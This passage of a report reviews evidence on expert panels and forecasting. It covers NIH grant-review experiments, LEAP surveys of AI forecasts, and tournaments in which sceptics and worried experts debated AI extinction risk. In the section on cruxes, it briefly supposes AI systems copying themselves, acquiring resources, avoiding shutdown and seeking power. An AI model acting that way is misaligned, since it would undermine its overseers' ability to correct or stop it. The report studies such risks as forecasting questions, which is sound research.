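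Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) arranged that in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*. They recruited 42 scientists who had reviewed for NIH, formed them into four panels and gave the panels applications from a pool of 25 on cancer research. As at NIH, each panel discussed only the half of its applications that its reviewers had scored best, spending about 15 minutes on each application. The table shows agreement on the discussed applications, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

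| | Reviewers before discussion | Reviewers after discussion | Whole panel after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within a panel | −0.22 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Agreement between panels | −0.01 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

Members of each panel disagreed before discussion and agreed fairly well afterwards, but agreement between panels was about zero both before and after. Pier and colleagues say it fell from 0.23, but that starting figure includes applications the panels never discussed.

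Some evidence suggests that panels did move apart. On the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points, a result on the edge of statistical significance. A loss of independence could produce a change of about this size. The average of three independent opinions varies less than a single opinion, so if the three reviewers on each panel all adopted the view of one of them, chosen at random, random differences between panels would grow by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. The actual factor was 1.8, but with only 12 applications, the match may be a coincidence.

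In one recorded meeting, all three reviewers gave an application a final score of 4. The chair remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns and that 4 was a very good score. One reviewer then switched to 5, a worse score, and the other two immediately did the same. Another panel discussed the same application and gave it a 3. Panels whose members challenged one another's scores more often also changed their scores more often, though four panels are too few to establish that the challenges caused the changes.

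If two panels are both close to the truth, their answers must also be close to each other. One application received a final score of 2 from one panel and 5 from another, so at least one panel was wrong by 1.5 points or more. An office could apply this test to a forecast that nobody can check yet by convening two panels that don't communicate and comparing their answers. A large gap proves that at least one panel is far off, while a small gap is weaker evidence that both are right, since both may have read the same misleading report. Agreement within a single panel is even weaker evidence, because discussion produces it whether or not the panel is right.

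### Other committees and the missing truth

Several other studies of grant review found little gain from meeting. Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment by Fogelholm and colleagues, who randomly divided 30 reviewers between two panels that judged the same 65 proposals. Discussion did not make the scores more reliable. Obrecht, Tibelius and D'Aloisio (2007), in *Examining the value added by committee discussion in the review of applications*, observed committees that awarded research fellowships and concluded that discussion made the results no fairer or more effective than the pre-meeting scores. According to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, some studies estimate that discussion moves only 10 to 13 percent of proposals across the funding line.

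Some panels and reviewers agree more closely. When two Australian panels independently judged 60 applications from early-career researchers, they reached the same funding decision on 83 percent of them. Panels that each funded about a third of the applications at random would agree on about 57 percent. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports that reviewers in the European Union's Marie Curie programme for researchers agreed closely both before and after their consensus meetings. The reviewers therefore had little disagreement to settle in those meetings.

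The choice of applications explains part of the contrast. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* points out that several of the lowest estimates of agreement came from studies of only the better applications, and that agreement is higher across the full range. Reviewers can tell a strong proposal from a hopeless one more easily than they can rank two strong ones. All the applications in Pier and colleagues' pool were eventually funded, some after revision, and the panels discussed only the better half, so their task was unusually hard.

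More independent opinions would make average scores more reliable, but few funders could find enough reviewers. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), which covers about 134,000 reviews at four Norwegian funders, estimates that each application would need between 8 and 15 separate reviewers for its average score to be reliable by the usual standard.

None of this shows which applications deserved the money. *Registered report protocol* quotes a recent literature review that calls peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". Even a strong correlation between review scores and later performance would be hard to interpret. *Does peer review choose the best science?* notes that if elite institutions generally produce more highly cited research, a committee could look perceptive by rewarding prestige without reading any applications. Experts may also disagree because they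 value different things, in which case no single score is correct. Differing values don't excuse disagreement about whether an epidemic will occur by 2035, because that question has one correct answer.

### Doctors who judge other doctors' care

In a similar comparison from medicine, thirteen experienced physicians reviewed the hospital records of 95 patients who had suffered serious complications, and rated whether medical care had caused the problem. They rated each record alone, discussed their differences with a partner and rated it again. Discussion raised the reliability of the ratings within pairs from 0.46 to 0.71, but reliability across different pairs rose only from 0.36 to 0.40.

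Even before discussing a record, partners also agreed more with each other than with other physicians, apparently because they had grown used to each other's standards. Members of a standing panel on AI might do the same, so that after a few meetings even their private first estimates would no longer be quite independent.

*Is There a Relationship Between Facility Peer Review Findings and Quality* (Ryder, Carey and colleagues, 2022) compared such judgments with outcomes. Clinicians in hospitals run by the US Veterans Health Administration review the care their colleagues gave. A hospital's review findings in 2019 were unrelated to measures of its quality that year, but closely related to its findings the year before. Each hospital seems to have its own habits of judgment, which experience had not corrected. The comparison is rough, because a review concerns one clinician's care and the quality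 measures describe a whole hospital. It also can't isolate the effect of discussion.

### Why the forecasting teams did better

The committee records match many of the laboratory findings. Discussion brought committee members closer together but made committees differ more from one another, as it did with the groups in Navajas and colleagues' experiment in Buenos Aires. NIH panels also begin with the reviewers' scores, an order that produced poor results in the hidden-profile experiments. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2019) found in *Laughter and the Chair* that the other panelists anchor their scores to the ones they have just heard.

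The forecasting teams fit the laboratory record less well. In experiments on hidden profiles, group members tend to dwell on what everybody already knows, but these teams shared new articles and became more accurate. They had months to work, compared with a grant panel's 15 minutes, and they wrote things down, so nobody had to remember what a teammate had found. They could also check a news report by opening it, while a grant panel has no such simple way to check a reviewer's sense that a method is "not very novel."

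Feedback probably matters too, because questions kept closing and members could see who had been right. This seems to conflict with the laboratory pairs, who went on treating each other as equals despite constant feedback, but each person there had only one partner and the task was purely visual. Members of a team of 15 with a public record of scores have more people to choose between and more reason to notice who is more accurate. The tournament did not test feedback separately, so any estimate of how much it contributed is a guess.

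A panel on AI can copy the long timetable and the written exchange, but it cannot give its members the same feedback on a question about 2035. Even the tournament's forecasters were less accurate when the outcome was further away. When they said they were 100 percent certain in the first fifth of the period a question was open, they were right only about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent in the last fifth. Most of these questions were open for months rather than years.

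## Surveys of what different fields believe about AI

The office's three specialists can learn from one another in a meeting only if they know different things, which is also a condition for a hidden profile. Surveys that ask experts from several fields the same questions, without letting them talk, offer some evidence on whether experts in different fields know different things.

### A panel that never meets

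The Forecasting Research Institute has run a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since June 2025. Members work alone to forecast the progress and effects of AI, and they write down their reasons. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, made up of highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies, and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In the first three surveys, the expert groups gave similar forecasts, with few statistically significant differences between them.

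*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports LEAP members' answers from February 2026 to several questions about the US economy. "Rapid progress" means that AI systems surpass humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Median forecast | Economists | Industry and policy experts | Computer scientists | Superforecasters |
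|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 20% | 23% | 15% | 15% |
| Annual growth to 2030 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Participation rate in 2050 | 60.0% | 59.0% | 59.3% | 60.0% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 55.0% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 55.8% |

Overall forecasts hardly differ by field, but forecasts that assume rapid AI progress do. If progress is rapid, the median computer scientist expects 5 percent growth, which is more than at least three quarters of the economists expect. Yet computer scientists think rapid progress is less likely than economists do. Each of these two groups had only about 50 members, so some of the gap may be chance. An office that asked only for overall forecasts would miss the gap, because the typical respondent in each group puts the chance of rapid progress at no more than about one in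 four.

Later surveys in 2026 mostly compare experts as a whole with superforecasters, and the two groups are again close. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups see an 80 percent chance that most LEAP members will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists (roughly, affordable AI that outperforms most professionals at non-physical work). If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives estimates of the chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median was 62 percent for experts, 70 percent for superforecasters and 35 percent for the public.

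People who give similar answers may not have similar knowledge, and their reasons are more informative about what they know. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that members of LEAP, surveyed in late 2025, often made similar forecasts for conflicting reasons. Some thought a financial bubble explained the high valuations of AI companies and the rush to build data centres. Others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues without adding staff. An economist may be better able to judge the first argument, and a computer scientist the second.

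### What economists disagree about

Karger and colleagues' own study ran from October 2025 to February 2026, with 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, and 38 superforecasters. Participants spent about eight hours on it. They forecast economic outcomes both overall and under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and gave the probability of each scenario. Only about 3 percent of the invited experts finished, so the sample may overrepresent people strongly interested in the subject.

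A person's field explained little of the variation in forecasts. The standard deviation of forecasts for growth to 2030, including each person's own uncertainty, was 1.49 percentage points among economists, 1.51 among AI experts and 1.50 when Karger and colleagues combined the two groups. If the groups had differed clearly, the combined spread would have been wider.

Most of the disagreement was therefore among people in the same field. Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become and largely agree on the economics. To test this, Karger and colleagues asked each participant for a middle forecast, a low one with a 10 percent chance of being too high, and a high one with a 10 percent chance of being too low. They fitted a curve to each person's three numbers and pooled the curves. They then divided the total variance into the part that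 comes from not knowing whether progress will be rapid, and the part that would remain if everyone knew. Finally, they divided both parts into individual uncertainty and disagreement between people. These are the results for economists' forecasts of growth to 2030:

| Share of total variance | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI progress is rapid | 4.9% | 0.3% |
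| Growth, given the answer to that | 78.7% | 16.1% |

Disagreement makes up 16.4 percent of the variance, and 98 percent of that disagreement concerns the effects of AI at a given level of capability. That share is 97 percent for AI experts and 96 percent for superforecasters. Disagreement matters more in the long run, accounting for about 40 percent of the variance in economists' forecasts of the participation rate in 2050, and again almost all of it concerns effects.

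Disagreement about capabilities contributes so little partly because these economists expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. If one economist gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance and another gives it 7 percent, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.13 points as a result. Karger and colleagues illustrate their method with two invented forecasters who expect growth of 8 and 6 percent under rapid progress and give it chances of 40 and 10 percent. Most of the disagreement between those two is about capabilities. The same could therefore be true of a panel that included people who expect explosive growth.

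The method also combines slow and moderate progress into a single category. Suppose two economists both expect 2.0 percent growth under slow progress and 2.6 percent under moderate progress, and both give rapid progress a 10 percent chance. One gives slow progress a 10 percent chance and the other gives it 60. They disagree only about capabilities, but their expected growth without rapid progress is 2.53 and 2.20 percent, and the method counts that gap as disagreement about effects. The real economists also differed widely on slow progress, with the middle half giving it between a 17 and 60 percent chance. But growth differs by only 0.6 points between the two scenarios, and a rough calculation suggests that the problem accounts for about a tenth of the disagreement attributed to effects.

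Participants may also have imagined different systems when they read the same scenario. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

If the main finding is right, an office that wants an economic forecast would gain little from inviting more machine-learning researchers just to settle how capable AI will be. It would do better to have its panel discuss how quickly firms will adopt AI and what will happen to the workers it replaces.

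### An invented hidden profile about AI

The following case is invented. An office asks a computer scientist, an economist and a policy researcher whether AI systems will settle most of a country's insurance claims without human review by 2032. All three have read that a large insurer abandoned a trial after costly errors. On that evidence alone, each would put the chance at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. Each also knows something the others don't:

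- The computer scientist knows that the errors came from a fault that newer systems don't have.
- The economist knows that insurers cannot find enough people to handle claims.
- The policy researcher knows that the regulator has drafted rules to permit automatic settlement.

If these facts are independent and each doubles the odds, each specialist has odds of 2 to 4 and answers 33 percent, which is also the panel's average. Someone who knew all three facts would have odds of 8 to 4 and answer 67 percent. Pooling their facts would therefore move all three specialists from leaning towards "no" to leaning towards "yes", but an office that only surveyed them would see the three fields agree on 33 percent.

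### How well the example fits real panels

The economists in the real study relied less on facts of this kind than on judgments about history. Their most common reason for expecting modest growth was that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. A computer scientist can understand this argument quickly and still give it little weight, perhaps because people can start using software faster than they could rewire a factory. In the invented case, if each specialist raises the odds by only a fifth for each colleague's fact, everyone ends at 42 percent and the panel still leans towards "no".

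Some judgments rest on facts that a specialist could explain to the rest of a panel. In LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. The experts disagreed about whether smaller disasters would first prompt governments to impose protective rules. A policy researcher could tell a panel how governments reacted to past disasters, and the other members could check those facts.

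Sometimes a panel lacks the relevant specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts of deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, made in June and July 2026. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would help much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep deaths high. Public health specialists would know most about those obstacles, but they are not one of LEAP's expert groups.

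The fields also share much of their information and some of their errors. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected the best AI system to score 14 percent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so this meant solving five.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. The experts seem to have known something the others didn't, but because all three groups erred in the same direction, pooling their knowledge would probably not have been enough to correct the error.

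Some forecasts, however, were accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results on five tests of AI. Two forecasts were almost exactly right, including one of 40 percent on a test of very hard mathematics, where the result was 40.7. Forecasters underestimated scores on tests of cybersecurity (62 percent forecast, 82 actual) and computer use (60 forecast, 72.6 actual), and overestimated the score on a programming test (88 forecast, 80.9 actual).

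Surveys can add to the information that participants share. Karger and colleagues suspect that the charts of past growth on every participant's screen drew forecasts towards historical rates. LEAP members saw a similar common starting point in April 2026, when they forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic's staff may have known about this ability earlier, but panelists can't freely share their employers' secrets, whereas members in laboratory experiments on hidden profiles can usually share everything on their sheets.

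Nobody can yet check a pooled forecast about AI. LEAP's question about slow, moderate or rapid progress will never have an independent answer, because the correct answer will be whichever scenario the panel's own members choose in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed out that it had presented this question incorrectly.

Surveys therefore cannot establish that a panel on AI has a hidden profile. The best sign of unshared knowledge in these results is that computer scientists and economists disagree about economic growth under rapid AI progress, although one field could be wrong. An office can look for such disagreements by asking every panelist to forecast the outcome under the same assumptions about AI. If the fields differ, it can use the meeting to discuss their reasons.

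### How forecasts change without a meeting

People also revise their forecasts because of events, so a panel that meets over several months would probably change its estimate even if the meetings had no effect. LEAP gives an idea of how much. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, its members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale of up to 10, with credit cards, a "technology of the decade", at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both times.

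| Average expected level | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 levels without any group discussion. Both groups may have been reacting to the same news, but the institute publishes its results, so members could also have read one another's forecasts. Individual answers changed more than the averages suggest. About 15 percent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11 percent lowered it by more than one. Some of these changes probably occurred only because people answer hard questions inconsistently when asked twice.

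If a panel had met during those nine months, its chair might easily have credited the meetings with the closer agreement. An office whose panel deliberates over a long period should therefore also survey similar experts who don't take part. It should credit the discussions only with the difference between the changes in the two groups' answers.

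## Tournaments in which experts argued about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has also run two projects in which people with opposing views on AI risk spent months trying to persuade one another. Both projects ended with the two sides still disagreeing widely. These projects resemble a panel on the future of AI more closely than any laboratory experiment does.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

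Between June and October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of them specialists in AI, forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. (A summary by Hadshar and the institute swaps the numbers of superforecasters and experts, though its own table lists 88 superforecasters.)

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made private forecasts, then discussed the questions online, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. Each group of superforecasters then merged with a group of experts for a second debate. Finally, everyone submitted individual forecasts again.

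The organisers offered money for persuading others and prizes for well-written reasons. For questions about years after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, in which people predict what the other experts and superforecasters will forecast and score better the closer they get. Hadshar gives the median forecasts at the end of the tournament:

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
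| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

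News about AI did not change many minds either. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the institute asked a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their forecasts.

### What the first 38 outcomes showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes how the forecasters did. Four of the questions were about AI's performance on tests, and the table shows the average probability each group had given to what happened.

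| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Each of the four results alone favours the experts' view of the pace of progress by between 2 and 4 to 1. If the results were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would favour that view by about 65 to 1, but all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence. Because they concern the pace of progress and not whether AI will kill anyone, they are weak grounds for an office to trust the experts' 3 percent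 for extinction over the superforecasters' 0.38 percent.

Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, and their forecasts there were less accurate. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

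Accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to views on long-run risk, so the scores are little help to an office choosing between the two sides. The test is weak, though, because few of the questions were about AI and none was about a disaster in 2100.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. Individuals had failed to beat either of two very simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The medians may have beaten the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule. This supports combining forecasts, but the institute compared kinds of people and ways of combining their answers. It did not show whether the months of debate made anyone more accurate, which would require comparing the same people's scores before and after the debate.

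### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Some critics thought the tournament's participants had not engaged with each other enough. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, using a smaller and more intensive format in April and May 2023. The format was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work with neutral moderators to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

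In the tournament, all 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Many of them were recruited through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

Before the debate, the sceptics read a series of essays arguing that AI could transform this century. The participants debated in an online forum for eight weeks, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for the source of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

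Everyone forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the two groups' median forecasts shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said their reason was how governments and the public had responded to AI. Only one cited something that sounds like an argument from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. Excluding one who corrected a typing error, five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

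The mean of all 22 forecasts fell from 14.5 to 12.1 percent, while the geometric mean of the two sides' medians barely changed (1.58 to 1.55 percent). Neither average is close to what a typical member of either side believed.

### Looking for questions that would change minds

The participants and researchers also looked for cruxes, which here meant questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. They came up with about 250 ideas, made quick forecasts on 33 and studied four in more depth.

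For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would then think about 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly informative crux for each side:

| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe, as seen today | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the crux event happens | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
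| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |

The last two rows, weighted by the probability of each case, must average to today's forecast. For the concerned participant, 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. At least half of the people on each side had a question that was roughly this informative or more so.

This arithmetic also limits how much a sceptic can expect to change. Someone whose forecast is 0.1 percent cannot consistently give more than a 10 percent chance to later holding a forecast of 1 percent or higher, because 10 percent of 1 percent is already the whole 0.1 percent. So a sceptic can be open to evidence and still expect to end up with roughly the same forecast.

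One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer should narrow the gap between their estimates of the risk from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 percent. Sceptics would worry more if such abilities appeared, and concerned participants would worry less if years passed without them.

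Most of the strong cruxes mattered to only one side. Concerned participants would learn most from progress in making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, while sceptics would learn most from new lethal technologies or from seeing AI systems seek power in harmful ways. More research on one side's questions would often do little to change the other side's views.

### Had they failed to understand each other?

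Some participants in the 2022 tournament criticised its format. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, who thought the organisers had spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions. In a comment on the institute's announcement, another participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback from a team of a dozen people, most of them anonymous. Another commenter noted that 51 percent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

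The 2023 project fixed much of this but still produced little agreement. At the end, participants listed the best arguments for both sides, and each side's summary of the other's arguments mostly matched what the other side wrote. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main reason for the disagreement.

However, the sceptics' summary of the concerned participants' case left out the first argument on the concerned participants' own list, that many things would all have to go right for humanity to survive. This omission matters because the sceptics' own list began with the opposite argument, that many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out. If five things each have a 50 percent chance of going wrong, the risk of extinction is 3 percent if all five must go wrong for humanity to die out, but 97 percent if all five must go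 right for humanity to survive. Two people could therefore agree about every step and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about whether safety or disaster is the default.

Even so, more of the same kind of debate would probably not have closed a gap this large. Adversarial collaborations between academics tend to have mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of the scholars reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift and 41 percent said it was complicated. Many of these scholars had tested their theories in joint experiments, which isn't possible for forecasts of a catastrophe in 2100.

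### Weak incentives and distrust

Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit such questions badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. The reward for being right would also be tiny. If the true chance of extinction is 3 percent, someone who answers 0.38 percent instead can expect to lose only about 0.0014 of a possible 2 points on the Brier score. If humanity is still here in 2100, that outcome will have been only 1.03 times as likely under the lower forecast as under the higher one.

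Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to find out what others believe, but not to agree with them. An expert could correctly predict that superforecasters would answer 0.38 percent, collect the reward, and still believe the right answer was 3 percent.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views once they no longer risked embarrassing feedback. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. This fits their explanation, but it would also fit a sincere disagreement about what happens once AI is far more capable than today's. The 2023 project can't distinguish between these explanations, because it paid participants by the hour and they also had nothing to gain from an accurate forecast for 2100.

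There are also signs of distrust. McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met in the tournament, and noticed none with substantial machine learning expertise. He recalled that many superforecasters suspected the latest progress was more of the hype that had preceded earlier disappointments. In the 2023 project, one sceptic wrote that the other side spent "too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity." About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as a priority, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. A superforecaster could reasonably have treated those experts' opinions as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

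But seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, so open hostility can't explain the result, though a subtler distrust might. One of the most informative cruxes for each side was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would take such a change mainly as a sign that surprising new evidence had appeared. If so, participants gave far more weight to a trusted colleague's change of mind than to an opponent's argument.

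### Different starting assumptions

Much of the disagreement was about what happens after powerful AI arrives. Both sides in the 2023 project thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They differed on how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median year in which participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

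In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, and experts put it at 6 percent. Without that assumption, the same people had forecast 0.225 and 2 percent. Assuming arrival by 2070 therefore reduced the gap only from about ninefold to sixfold.

The two sides of the 2023 project gave much closer estimates when the question covered the next thousand years and included severe harm, such as a collapse in population or well-being, as well as extinction. The median sceptic answered 30 percent and the median concerned participant 40 percent. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing and how complete a disaster would be.

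Rosenberg and colleagues trace these differences to broader views of the world. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics wanted to see confirmed by events.

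This explanation seems the best supported of the four, partly because people in the tournament who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biological and nuclear disasters. Still, "worldview" can easily become a name for any disagreement the other explanations don't account for. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments in general or only on AI, and the project did not test this. Some of the correlation between risks could also come from how people use very small numbers. In a survey of the public mentioned in the same online discussion, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold.

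Knowledge and prior outlook are also hard to separate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts in its 2025 survey who knew least about safety concepts were the least concerned. Learning the concepts may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them.

### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that people who meet certain conditions cannot agree to disagree. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* gives the conditions:

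- They have identical priors, meaning that they would give the same probabilities if they had no private evidence.
- They revise those probabilities rationally, by Bayes' rule.
- Their current probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge, so each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

Their current probabilities must then be equal, even if they have never told each other what their evidence is.

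The reason is that people can infer something about someone's evidence from the probability that person gives. In the polarization example, separate evidence raised the researcher and the biosecurity specialist from 20 to 50 percent each. If each knows the other's starting estimate and that their evidence is independent, each can work out that the other's evidence multiplied the odds by four. Both can then move to 80 percent without sharing the evidence itself. In more complicated cases they may need to announce revised numbers several times, but they cannot stop at numbers that they both know to be different.

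The condition that most clearly failed in the AI debates was that participants have identical priors. Suppose a sceptic starts with a 0.1 percent probability of catastrophe and a concerned colleague with 5 percent, and they agree that some new evidence multiplies the odds by ten. The sceptic moves to 1 percent and the colleague to 34 percent, so the gap in percentage points grows even though both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. To reach the concerned side's initial 25 percent, the median sceptic would need evidence more than 300 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

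Participants in the tournament also lacked common knowledge, because the people most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts. This condition came closer to holding in 2023, when the two sides discussed their forecasts directly. It is unclear whether everyone reasoned rationally, and some participants evidently doubted that their opponents did. The stalemate is therefore consistent with the theorem, which can't be used to determine which side was wrong.

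### What laboratory findings would have predicted

The two camps converged less than the experiments on copying would have suggested. In the trials that Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed, diversity fell by about 64 percent on average when estimates converged. In the 2023 project, the part of the diversity that comes from the distance between the two camps' means fell by about 30 percent, and some of that was a response to the news. People readily move towards a stranger's guess about the length of a border, but many participants in the project had held their views for years and knew that equally capable people shared them.

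Research on polarization predicts that while superforecasters talked only to superforecasters and experts only to experts, each group should have moved further in its own direction, as the citizens of Boulder and Colorado Springs did. Once the groups merged, they should have moved back towards each other, like Vinokur and Burnstein's students. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues' conclusion covers the whole four months, so it is consistent with a small drift apart followed by a small return, but not with large movements that lasted. The weak convergence does fit one finding from the earlier experiments, in which opposing camps converged less on topics whose arguments they had already heard.

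The two sides exchanged their arguments, but this didn't lead them to an answer that neither had started with. In an ordinary hidden profile, pooling what they knew should have done so. The result looks more like the failures that Faulmüller and colleagues attributed to members keeping their first preferences. But the best cruxes concerned facts that no participant had yet, such as what AI systems will be able to do by 2030. Discussion can't supply those facts, but it can establish which ones to watch for.

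An office whose panel split into similar camps would do better to report each camp's estimate and the events that would change it than to publish an average of 12 percent. It could also check whether its decision depends on which camp is right. In surveys before and after the tournament, both groups gave AI the largest share of additional money and researchers for reducing existential risks. One sceptic in the 2023 project argued that a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25 percent chance.

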